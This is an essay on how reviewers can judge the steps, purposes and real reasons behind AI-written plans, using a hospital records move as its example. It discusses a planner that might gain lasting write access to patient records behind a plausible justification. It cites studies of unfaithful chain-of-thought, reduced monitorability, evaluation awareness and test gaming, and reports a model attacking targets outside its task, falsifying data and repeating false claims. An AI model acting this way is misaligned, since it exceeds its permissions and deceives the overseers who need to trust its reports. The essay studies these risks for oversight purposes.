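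The researchers chose six tasks, three where the agent's original plan was sound and three where it was flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust was calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 for quality, the top rating, or distrusted one rated lower.

| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, range across the four groups | Plan quality before editing | Average after editing, in the two groups that could edit |
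|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros with dollars, then sell dollars for euros | Two transactions in one step | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card debt from savings and check the next bill | A step that didn't match the right action | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | A step that didn't match the right action | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set weekday alarms and change one of them | None | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
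| Book a return flight to Amsterdam | None | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a week in Japan | None | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Participants' trust in the plans was calibrated 50% of the time, no better than if they had accepted all six original plans and been right about three. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each of the flawed ones. The researchers attribute this to how plausible the plans were. All of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required, and one participant commented that they looked nice and left no room for improvement.

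Letting people edit the plans didn't improve their judgement. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. Their edits worsened all three of the plans that were sound to begin with. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when nobody edited the plan or supervised the agent, and 75% when people edited the plan but didn't supervise. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

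The currency task was the exception, and it shows again how much depends on what counts as a step. The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. Its plan put both transactions into a single step, which makes sense to a person, but the agent then carried out only one of them. When participants couldn't edit the plan, the task failed every time. Editing allowed them to split the step in two, and the success rate rose to 10% in one group and 13% in the other. The tutorial had explained the format, but most people still didn't see that the agent would carry out only part of the step, even though they could understand what the step told it to do.

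Plans with the right steps often still failed. Of the 717 cases where the plan had the top rating, the agent produced the wrong result in 235, about a third. Nearly half of those failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as an incorrect value, and nearly all the rest came from invalid actions. Supervising the agent helped most in the Japan task, where it often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. People who only supervised succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who neither helped plan nor supervised. The plan didn't specify an itinerary, so the mistake became visible only when the agent chose one.

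The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model by 2026 standards, so its failure rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The findings about users may stay relevant longer, because they concern how people react to a tidy list of steps, and newer models write tidier lists. These findings still need some caution because the researchers measured trust and didn't test whether participants understood the plans. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for a good plan, so they had less reason to look closely than a hospital manager does. They also saw only the steps, without the reasoning or forecasts that other experiments have added.

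### The steps of Plan A

The hospital's reviewer can test her understanding of Plan A by working out the situation at different times, which the plan doesn't state. For example, step 4 deletes the old copy 14 days after the switch on day 9, so the deletion happens on day 23.

| Period | Copies of the records | Copy the clinics use | What the maintenance account can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From step 2 to day 9 | Old and new | Old | Both copies |
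| Day 9 to day 23 | Old and new | New | Both copies |
| After day 23 | New only | New | The only copy, with no end date |

If she can produce this table without looking at the planner's explanation, she can restate the plan and could brief a technician on it. She would notice if the clinics switched on the wrong day or someone deleted the old copy on day 15.

The last row comes from steps 2 and 4 together. Giving a maintenance account write access during a move is ordinary, and so is deleting an old copy that nobody uses. After both steps, the planner's account can change the only copy of every patient's record, and the plan mentions no other copy that would show what a record used to contain. The account couldn't change anything without step 2. If step 4 were skipped, the old copy would still be available for comparison, but it would be a weak check because the account can change that copy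 too.

The reviewer could miss this and still understand each step as the planner wrote it. The same step can be accurately described as "give the planner's maintenance account write access to both sites" or as "let an AI system change the allergies and prescriptions in the records that doctors are using". The first wording is natural for a plan because it is an instruction to a technician, but the second is more likely to make a reviewer stop and ask a question.

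Plan A sets no end date for the account's access, so if the account can still change records a year after the move, there is no departure from the plan for her to notice. She can, however, see that the end date is missing before she approves the plan. To decide whether the account should keep its access on day 24, she needs to know what the access is for.

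## Understanding what the steps are for

The purpose of a step is what it contributes to a later step or to the goal. A cook salts sliced aubergine to draw out some of its water, so that the slices will brown in the pan. If someone keeps asking her what each thing is for, her answers end at the finished dish. Anscombe's man at the pump gives the same kind of answers. Philosophers call this chain of purposes a means-end structure. A reviewer understands the purposes in a plan when she can follow this structure from any step to the goal.

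Most steps also have side effects. Salting aubergine makes it salty, for example, so the cook may have to rinse it. A step can also stay in a plan after the reason for it has gone. Many recipes recommend salting to remove bitterness, although growers have bred most of the bitterness out of modern varieties. A cook who knows what the salt was for can decide whether to skip it.

### Causal links

Researchers in AI planning, a branch of computer science, write programs that search for a series of actions leading to a goal. They gave the means-end structure an exact form decades before language models began to write plans. In their programs, each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are what it makes true or false.

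*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (the initials stand for "partial-order causal-link") defines a plan as four sets, ⟨A, L, O, B⟩:

- A contains the actions.
- L contains the causal links.
- O contains ordering constraints, which put some actions before others and leave the rest in any order.
- B contains binding constraints, which settle details such as the object that an action applies to.

A reviewer who knows A, O and B knows roughly what the steps are. The causal links show what the steps are for. A link from step S to step T, written S –p→ T, means that S produces a condition p that T needs. By including the link, the planner commits to getting p from S.

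Suppose a traveller has her train ticket on her phone. Charging the phone at home (S) gives it power (p), which she needs in order to show the ticket to the inspector (T). If she watches films on the phone while she waits for the train, the battery may be empty when the inspector arrives. Watching films is therefore a threat, meaning a step that could undo p. Formally, a step U threatens the link S –p→ T if U's effects include "not p" and the ordering constraints allow U to happen between S and T. The traveller can remove the threat by watching the films before she charges the phone or after the inspector has been. She can also watch them on her laptop, which changes a binding instead of the order. Planning programs can remove threats in the same three ways.

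In *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, Weld (1994) uses "refinement" to mean building a plan by gradually adding actions and constraints. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* show how causal links guide this process. The program looks for a flaw, which is either a threat or a precondition that has no causal link yet. To establish the precondition, it finds an action that can come earlier and produce the condition, adds that action if the plan doesn't already contain it, and records the link. Such a program adds an action only because something else in the plan needs its effect, so every action starts out with a purpose.

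Language models write plans as text, and may include a step because similar plans usually have one. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether each step has a purpose.

Checking for threats also works only as well as the list of preconditions and effects. In the bathroom plan, a program could detect that the limescale remover threatens the scrubbing only if the list included the facts that scrubbing requires breathable air and that acid and bleach together make the air unbreathable.

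### The links of Plan A

The hospital's reviewer can draw the links of Plan A without any formal notation:

- Copying the records (step 1) puts a copy at the new data centre. The planner needs this copy for the repairs, and the clinics need it for the switch.
- Giving the maintenance account write access (step 2) allows the planner to change records at both sites, which it needs to do in order to repair mismatches.
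- The repairs make the two copies match, so that doctors find the same information after the switch on day 9 as before it.
- The switch (step 3) moves the clinics off the old copy, which has to happen before anyone can safely delete it.
- The deletion (step 4) leaves the hospital group with one set of records, at the new site.

The planner mentions the repairs only as the reason for step 2, not as one of the four numbered steps. The reviewer has to add them to the plan before she can say what the access is for, because a link must connect a step to something else in the plan.

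Once she has done that, she can see that the access is for the repairs and the repairs are for the switch. Nothing in Plan A requires the access after day 9, so from then on the planner's power to change every patient's record serves no purpose.

The planner might reply that it wants to keep the old copy up to date until day 23, in case the clinics have to go back to it. That would be a real purpose, and it would deal with the records that clinics enter after the switch. But the planner would have to add it to the plan, and it would justify only 14 more days of access, because there can't be any mismatches after someone deletes one of the copies.

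A missing end date is a natural mistake for a planner that works backward from the goal. Such a planner adds a step only when something later needs its effect, and nothing in the move needs the account to lose its access. The access therefore stays in place unless another step removes it. If the reviewer adds "the maintenance account can't change any records after day 9" to the goal, the plan needs a step that removes the access.

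Links can also show that a step is missing. Before approving the deletion, the reviewer can ask what has to be true for it to be safe. One condition is that nothing still uses the old site. Step 3 establishes this for the clinics but not for equipment such as a laboratory machine, so she knows somebody has to check whether any equipment still uses it.

This works only if the reviewer and the planner agree about what each action requires and does. A reviewer who believes software can repair records without permission to change them will see no point in step 2, even if the planner tells her it is for the repairs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat explanation as a way to reconcile the two parties' mental models, so a useful explanation supplies the fact the listener lacks. They compare it to a physician explaining a diagnosis more technically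 to a colleague than to a patient. They also warn that an AI system could use its knowledge of the listener to deceive her.

### What a planner works to secure

Suppose that on day 8 several hundred records still don't match. The steps of Plan A don't determine what the planner will do next. If the planner chose day 9 to leave enough time for repairs, it will probably postpone the switch. If it chose day 9 because a new clinic opens that morning and can't connect to the old site, it will probably switch on time and repair the remaining records afterwards. To predict which it will do, a reviewer needs to know why the planner chose day 9.

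In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why purposes support such predictions. On his account, a person who intends something looks for means to it and rejects options that would get in its way. While acting, she checks whether it is coming about and adjusts if it isn't. She does none of this for an effect she merely foresees.

Bratman illustrates the difference with two bombers, both of whom expect to kill children. Terror Bomber wants to kill the children in a school, because he thinks their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. Strategic Bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory, and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. If each of them considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to reject it, because it would ruin his plan. Strategic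 Bomber doesn't, because he would still bomb the factory if the school were empty.

The difference between intended and foreseen effects also appears in the causal links. An effect that some later step needs is part of a link, so if it fails to occur, a program that works by refinement looks for another way to establish that precondition. The program never tries to restore an effect that nothing needs, because that effect isn't part of any link. This is true whether or not a program can have intentions as people do.

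For Plan A, the reviewer might imagine a technician closing the maintenance account on day 10. If the access was only for the repairs, the planner should carry on without it. If the planner asked for the access back, or looked for another way to change the records, the access would be serving a purpose the reviewer hadn't heard about. Such predictions assume that the stated purposes actually guide the planner, which a reviewer can't take for granted.

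Bratman also considers an objection he calls the problem of the package deal. Strategic Bomber thought about the children's deaths and chose to go ahead, so he seems to have chosen a package that includes them, and therefore to have intended them. Bratman replies that a person can choose a package without intending every part of it, since he won't look for ways to bring about the parts he merely accepts. This is a convincing account of how Strategic Bomber will behave, but it doesn't make his plan acceptable, and the children die whether or not he intends their deaths. A reviewer who asks only about purposes may miss a foreseen harm, as may one who reads only the steps.

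### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have long stated the purpose of their orders, because plans often break down when nobody can ask for new orders. A US Army order gives a unit both a task and a purpose. The commander adds a short statement of intent, which covers the purpose of the whole operation and what the situation should be when it ends. Subordinates are expected to use this statement to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits the situation. The practice goes back largely to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century.

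For example, a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge overnight, and a flood sweeps the bridge away. If the purpose was to let the rest of the brigade cross at dawn, he should look for another crossing and report what he finds. If the purpose was to stop the enemy from crossing, the flood has already done that, and his platoon is free for something else. The order is the same in both cases, so once the bridge is gone he can't work out what to do from the order alone.

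A commander states her intent so that her subordinates can improvise, and a reviewer who approves a purpose may be giving the planner the same freedom. This is risky if the purpose is loosely worded. For example, the quickest way to make two sets of records match is to delete every record that differs. The language model in the MONA experiment did something similar when it wrote tests that were trivial to pass. Commanders therefore also state what their subordinates must not do, and the hospital's reviewer needs to set similar limits. She might approve the purpose "both copies match by day 9" on the condition that the planner never deletes a record to achieve it.

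### Whether giving reasons helps

Telling people the purpose of a suggested step should help them notice when the step no longer serves that purpose. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory that tested how much of an agent's reasoning to show its operator.

In the first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant had to accept or reject it. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Messages from headquarters gave participants all the information they needed to judge whether a suggestion was right, such as news that a hazard had cleared. The participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats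 and answer questions about the situation.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggested detour. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report behind it.

The second experiment gave 60 new participants more information. The map now showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as the original route, and the agent's reasons covered both routes and the weight it gave to each hazard.

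| Average per participant | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and the report's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

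In the first experiment, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were given the reason. This is probably because a participant who reads that a detour avoids a bomb can connect it with the earlier message that the bomb has gone. Adding the report's age undid most of the benefit. The researchers had hoped that the age would encourage participants to question the information. But someone who knows that a report is four hours old still can't tell whether the bomb is there, and the researchers concluded that the age created ambiguity, which led people to defer to the agent.

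More reasoning didn't always help, and in the second experiment none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Participants who could see the hazards on both routes accepted fewer wrong suggestions, even when the suggestions came without reasons. But they also rejected between three and four of the 12 right ones, compared with about one in the first experiment, so their overall decisions were no better.

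Two other results from the first experiment are relevant to what a legibility rule could measure. Wright and colleagues tested participants' comprehension of events, and the groups' scores didn't differ significantly. The reason clearly improved people's decisions, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment couldn't show whether it also improved their understanding. The group that made the best decisions also gave the agent the lowest scores for trust and usability, so an organisation that chose the style of explanation its reviewers liked could easily end up with one that leads to worse decisions.

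RoboLeader followed a script and its reasons were a few words long, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to pages of fluent explanation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to current practice. They recruited 214 people online and gave each of them five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which was a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The researchers then compared four conditions:

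- Assumptions: participants chose a step and said what the AI system might have assumed that led to it, either by picking from a list or by writing their own answer.
- What-if: participants chose the most critical step and considered how the outcome would change if it failed or were altered.
- Both: participants answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.
- None: participants clicked a button to proceed.

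The assumptions prompt is closely related to causal links. An assumption is often a condition that a step needs but no earlier step produces, because the planner takes it to be true already. To answer the what-if prompt, people follow the effects of a failure through the rest of the plan, which is closer to forecasting.

People who answered the assumptions prompt were the least likely to accept flawed work, and people who answered the what-if prompt were the most likely. This difference was statistically significant but small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so the evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Using both prompts didn't produce a significant improvement either, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than either prompt alone.

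The paper also reports contradictory results for the assumptions group. In the raw results, this group was the most accurate at judging whether the work contained an error. In a statistical model that adjusts for the tasks and for differences between participants, the same group was the least accurate, at 33%, against 52% for people with no prompt and 58% for the what-if group. The model also shows people doing better on flawed work than on sound work, the opposite of the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the model had counted wrong answers as right ones, but the researchers describe its results as consistent with the raw ones and don't explain the discrepancy. Until they do, the comparison between the prompts is tentative.

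The 12 interviews that Ghosh and colleagues ran alongside the experiment help explain how the prompts work. Only four participants read the plan first when they reviewed the AI system's work. Five started with the draft, and three used the plan only for occasional reference. Both prompts led people to return to steps they hadn't examined. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. After reading the prompt about assumptions, the participant went back to a step and noticed that it relied on information missing from the source material.

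The hospital's reviewer could ask the same question about step 2. The planner may have assumed that hospital staff would close the maintenance account when the move was over. If so, someone at the hospital needs to close it on day 9, and nobody has told them.

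## The planner's own reasons

Step 2 of Plan A gives the planner's maintenance account write access, which the planner says is for repairing mismatches. A reviewer can confirm that the access would help with the repairs. She still won't know whether that is why the planner asked for it, because the plan's four steps would be the same if it had a different reason.

### One justification, two planners

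Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it and may also be her own reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Both Chancellors could give the same speech about obesity without saying anything false.

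A justification consists of normative reasons, which show that a plan is good whether or not the planner acted on them. The planner's own reasons are motivating reasons, the considerations that actually led it to produce the plan.

A person can also have two reasons and act on only one. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who vacuums early in the morning knows that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but they might be acting on only one of these reasons. Donald Davidson relied on this point when he argued in 1963 that a person's reasons for acting are causes of the action. If he was right, a reviewer can look for a planner's reasons as she would for any other cause, by removing a consideration and seeing whether the plan changes.

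The justification for step 2 is that the planner can repair mismatches faster than hospital staff can. Plan A is ready for the switch on day 9, while Plan B, which leaves the repairs to staff, takes 12 days. A planner trying to move the records with as little disruption as possible could propose Plan A with this justification. So could a planner trying to get lasting access to the records, since the move gives it an occasion to ask. The justification would be correct in both cases, and the two planners would behave differently only if something changed.

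| Change | Planner that wants a smooth move | Planner that wants lasting access |
|---|---|---|
| Staff turn out to be able to repair records just as quickly | Drops step 2 | Keeps step 2 and finds another justification |
| The two copies match from the start | No longer asks for access | Still asks for access |

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of a decision, and merely plausible if it sounds right but gives a different cause. Suppose a manager turns down a job applicant because the interview ran into her lunch break and she stopped listening. She might write that the applicant lacked experience, which sounds much better than the real cause. Her explanation is plausible, and the applicant may really have lacked experience, but it isn't faithful because that isn't why she turned the applicant down.

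Training may favour plausible reasons. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that training rewards language models for giving reasons that human evaluators find good and safe. It concludes that a model's written reasoning becomes a "social object", shaped by what people accept as an explanation. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often the reasons are false.

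A reviewer could look for the planner's own reasons in the reasoning it wrote while producing the plan, its behaviour when circumstances change, its answers to questions, and its internal states.

### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text accurately records how the model reached its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (B). If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

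*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also depended on the type of hint. Across the 12 models, it was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, which is worrying for a planner that writes plans for people whose opinions it has been given.

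A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same data and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models and was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model whose reasoning disclosed the most. So even with that model, a reviewer who saw only the finished plan would probably miss the disclosure.

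These percentages depend partly on the classification method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to opinion, agreement between the methods fell almost to chance.

Researchers also disagree about what the rates mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint without reasoning unfaithfully, because the test assumes that a step-by-step account could capture everything the model computes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats a low rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but warns that a high rate doesn't prove the reasoning is faithful. A model might mention the hint but omit other influences, or write other steps that had no effect on its answer.

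The most reassuring evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task is too hard to do without one. The researchers gave three models maths problems that the models couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were easy to read, and others took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and a model plausibly left out both its steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. A second model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those in which it hadn't.

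METR got these results with a relaxed standard of faithfulness, which accepts reasoning that shows every step from clue to answer even if it claims that the numbers came from a dream. This is enough to detect that a model used a clue, but a reviewer who wants to know why the planner did something also needs its stated reasons to be true. The researchers also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. The most important gap in Plan A is the missing end date, which a planner could leave out on purpose without writing anything about it, because the omission takes no working out.

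Even when the reasoning is there to read, it may not be clear which part of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for small models solving maths problems. They stopped a written solution at each step and had the model continue from that point 50 times, counting how often it reached the same final answer as the original solution. If V is the probability of reaching that answer before a step and Q is the probability after it, the step's importance, which they call its advantage, is:

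A = Q − V

In one solution, two steps read almost alike because both raise the possibility of a mistake. One left the probability of a correct answer unchanged, an advantage of zero. The other led the model to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, and the more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. They also found that a model was often likely to reach the right answer from the first step. For one model, this was true of 61% of responses with its reasoning mode on and 24% with it off. A chain of thought can therefore appear to show a model reaching a decision when the outcome was already likely before the reasoning began.

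### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. In the main tests, a second model tried to answer questions about what Astra had done. It saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse, while those that saw only the actions and outputs did better.

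Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought, though not in every test. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. This result shows that a current model's justification can differ from its own reasons. On the same questions, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, even though its reasoning was less open.

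OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. More control over this text can make it less trustworthy as evidence. Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. Work by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold, so METR's 2025 result probably covers fewer of the tasks that today's models do.

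The findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide the reasoning a task depends on inside unrelated text. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI therefore decided it could release the model. But it also says that if future generations show similar decreases, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many forms of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. A company has little incentive to exaggerate this kind of weakness in its own product, so the admission is fairly strong evidence.

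Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra, a design that runs the same layers of a network repeatedly. Their greater worry was that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't follow models' reasoning steps at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture isn't what gave Astra more control over its reasoning.

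### Behaviour when circumstances change

A reviewer can test a planner's reasons without relying on the planner's account of them by changing the circumstances and checking whether the plan changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this kind of test. The system collects 30 responses to a prompt, and another AI model looks for behaviour that seems odd. An AI agent then runs five to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

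Google's Gemma-3-27B model based its explanation of a piece of code on the names of a function's inputs instead of the arithmetic. The function, randomNum, had inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in one of 30 responses.

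A full investigation cost between one and two dollars, so a hospital could afford the same approach. Suppose the planner asks for write access in 28 of 30 runs of the original request. The hospital then tells it that staff can repair records just as quickly, and the planner still asks for access in 27 of 30 runs. Repair speed can't be the main cause of step 2, even if the planner gives it as the reason. If the planner asked for access in only two runs, its stated justification would look much more like its own reason.

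An experiment like this tests only the considerations that someone thinks to change. Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanations their agent wrote were often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases, so they counted only the measured effects of the edits as evidence.

A planner may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The GPT-6 Astra System Card includes results from the AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. More explicit instructions against internet access reduced this to two of 500. But Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

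Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had a similar difficulty. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. But in Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are little evidence of how well aligned the model is.

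### Answers to questions

The simplest way to find out why a planner did something is to ask it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can answer such questions by showing a model a transcript of its own behaviour and asking whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed that behaviour. Training on thousands of experiments made two models much better at this, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same transcript.

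The researchers then asked whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outsider lacks. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no evidence of privileged access. Earlier research had given mixed results, and larger models may differ. But if the finding holds for planners, a planner's account of its reasons is about as reliable as that of an outsider who has studied its record equally closely.

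Open-ended explanations were less reliable than yes-or-no answers. After training, the models' explanations helped weak AI systems predict what the models would do, but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In Apollo's tests, Astra also answered some follow-up questions by repeating false claims to a human or failing to correct earlier falsifications. Asking is still useful, because an answer gives the reviewer something specific to test. For example, the hospital can check a planner's claim that it would drop step 2 if staff could do the repairs.

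### Readings of internal states

A language model's internal states are the numbers it computes while processing text, and researchers have built tools that translate some of them into words. Karvonen and colleagues tried three of these tools, which had helped earlier studies uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. An AI agent read a transcript and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either without a tool or with up to five uses of one.

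None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, for either of the models under study or for any of the three models that served as the agent. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that mattered, but rarely the link between them. The link was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Such a tool might similarly show that the hospital's planner was representing both "write access" and "repairs" when it wrote step 2, which the reviewer could have guessed from the plan.

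Narrower methods do better. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as an AI monitor that read all of it, and probes applied afterward did better. But a probe tests only for something chosen in advance, and training it takes examples where the answer is known. A hospital won't have a collection of planners known to have lasting access as a goal.

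### Stated reasons persuade

A reviewer who reads a planner's reasoning may be worse off than one who doesn't, if the reasoning leads her to discount what she knows herself. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this in November 2025 with 752 people recruited online. Each person judged 40 job candidates, guided by the results of ten past hiring decisions. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

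For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI system both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also had a rating of personality fit, which was the most important of the three. The researchers told them that the AI system didn't have this rating. One group saw only the recommendations, another also saw brief reasoning, and the rest saw extensive reasoning.

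| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI system, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI system, participants knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy when participants knew more | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Seeing the reasoning increased participants' agreement most when they had a good reason to disagree, and it reduced how much they benefited from information only they had. Deciding for themselves first didn't prevent this. The effects were a few percentage points on an artificial task, and experts might respond differently.

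Participants saw an edited version of the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The brief version contained only one of the extensive version's three lines of argument but was about as persuasive. Chen and colleagues didn't compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning. But participants couldn't tell whether the reasoning they read had produced the recommendation, so a false account that read equally well would presumably have persuaded them too.

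This seems to conflict with the convoy experiment, where a short reason helped people reject bad detours. But those participants could check the reason against messages from headquarters, while the reasoning in the hiring task couldn't include personality fit. The hospital's reviewer might know that the group often forgets to close outside accounts when a project ends. The planner may not have this information, and a fluent explanation of why write access speeds up repairs could lead her to give the group's habit too little weight.

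### Whether an AI system has reasons

An AI planner may not have reasons at all. According to Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, people who act for a reason typically know that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. The tests for privileged access found no sign of anything similar in two small models. Many philosophers also think that a person who acts for a reason must see something in favor of the action. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Warren Quinn, a man turns on a radio because of a brute disposition to do so and sees no point in it. He doesn't seem to be acting for a reason, and the same may be true of a model that adds a step because similar plans contain one.

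The encyclopedia also separates motivating reasons from explanatory reasons, which explain an action whether or not the agent acted in light of them. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so the fact that he believes she has explains the killing, but he doesn't consider that fact when he decides. Many influences that experiments find in AI models are only explanatory. The names "max" and "min" explain Gemma's mistake, but they don't count in favour of giving a wrong answer.

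Other philosophers argue that animals and young children act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good. A dog, for example, scratches at the door to be let out. Most philosophers also no longer think that motivating reasons are mental states. They now take a reason to be a consideration, such as the fact that a clinic opens on day 9. This makes it easier to ask which considerations a plan responds to before settling what kind of mind, if any, the planner has. But most accounts still require the agent to believe or know the consideration, so a planner would need something that works like belief.

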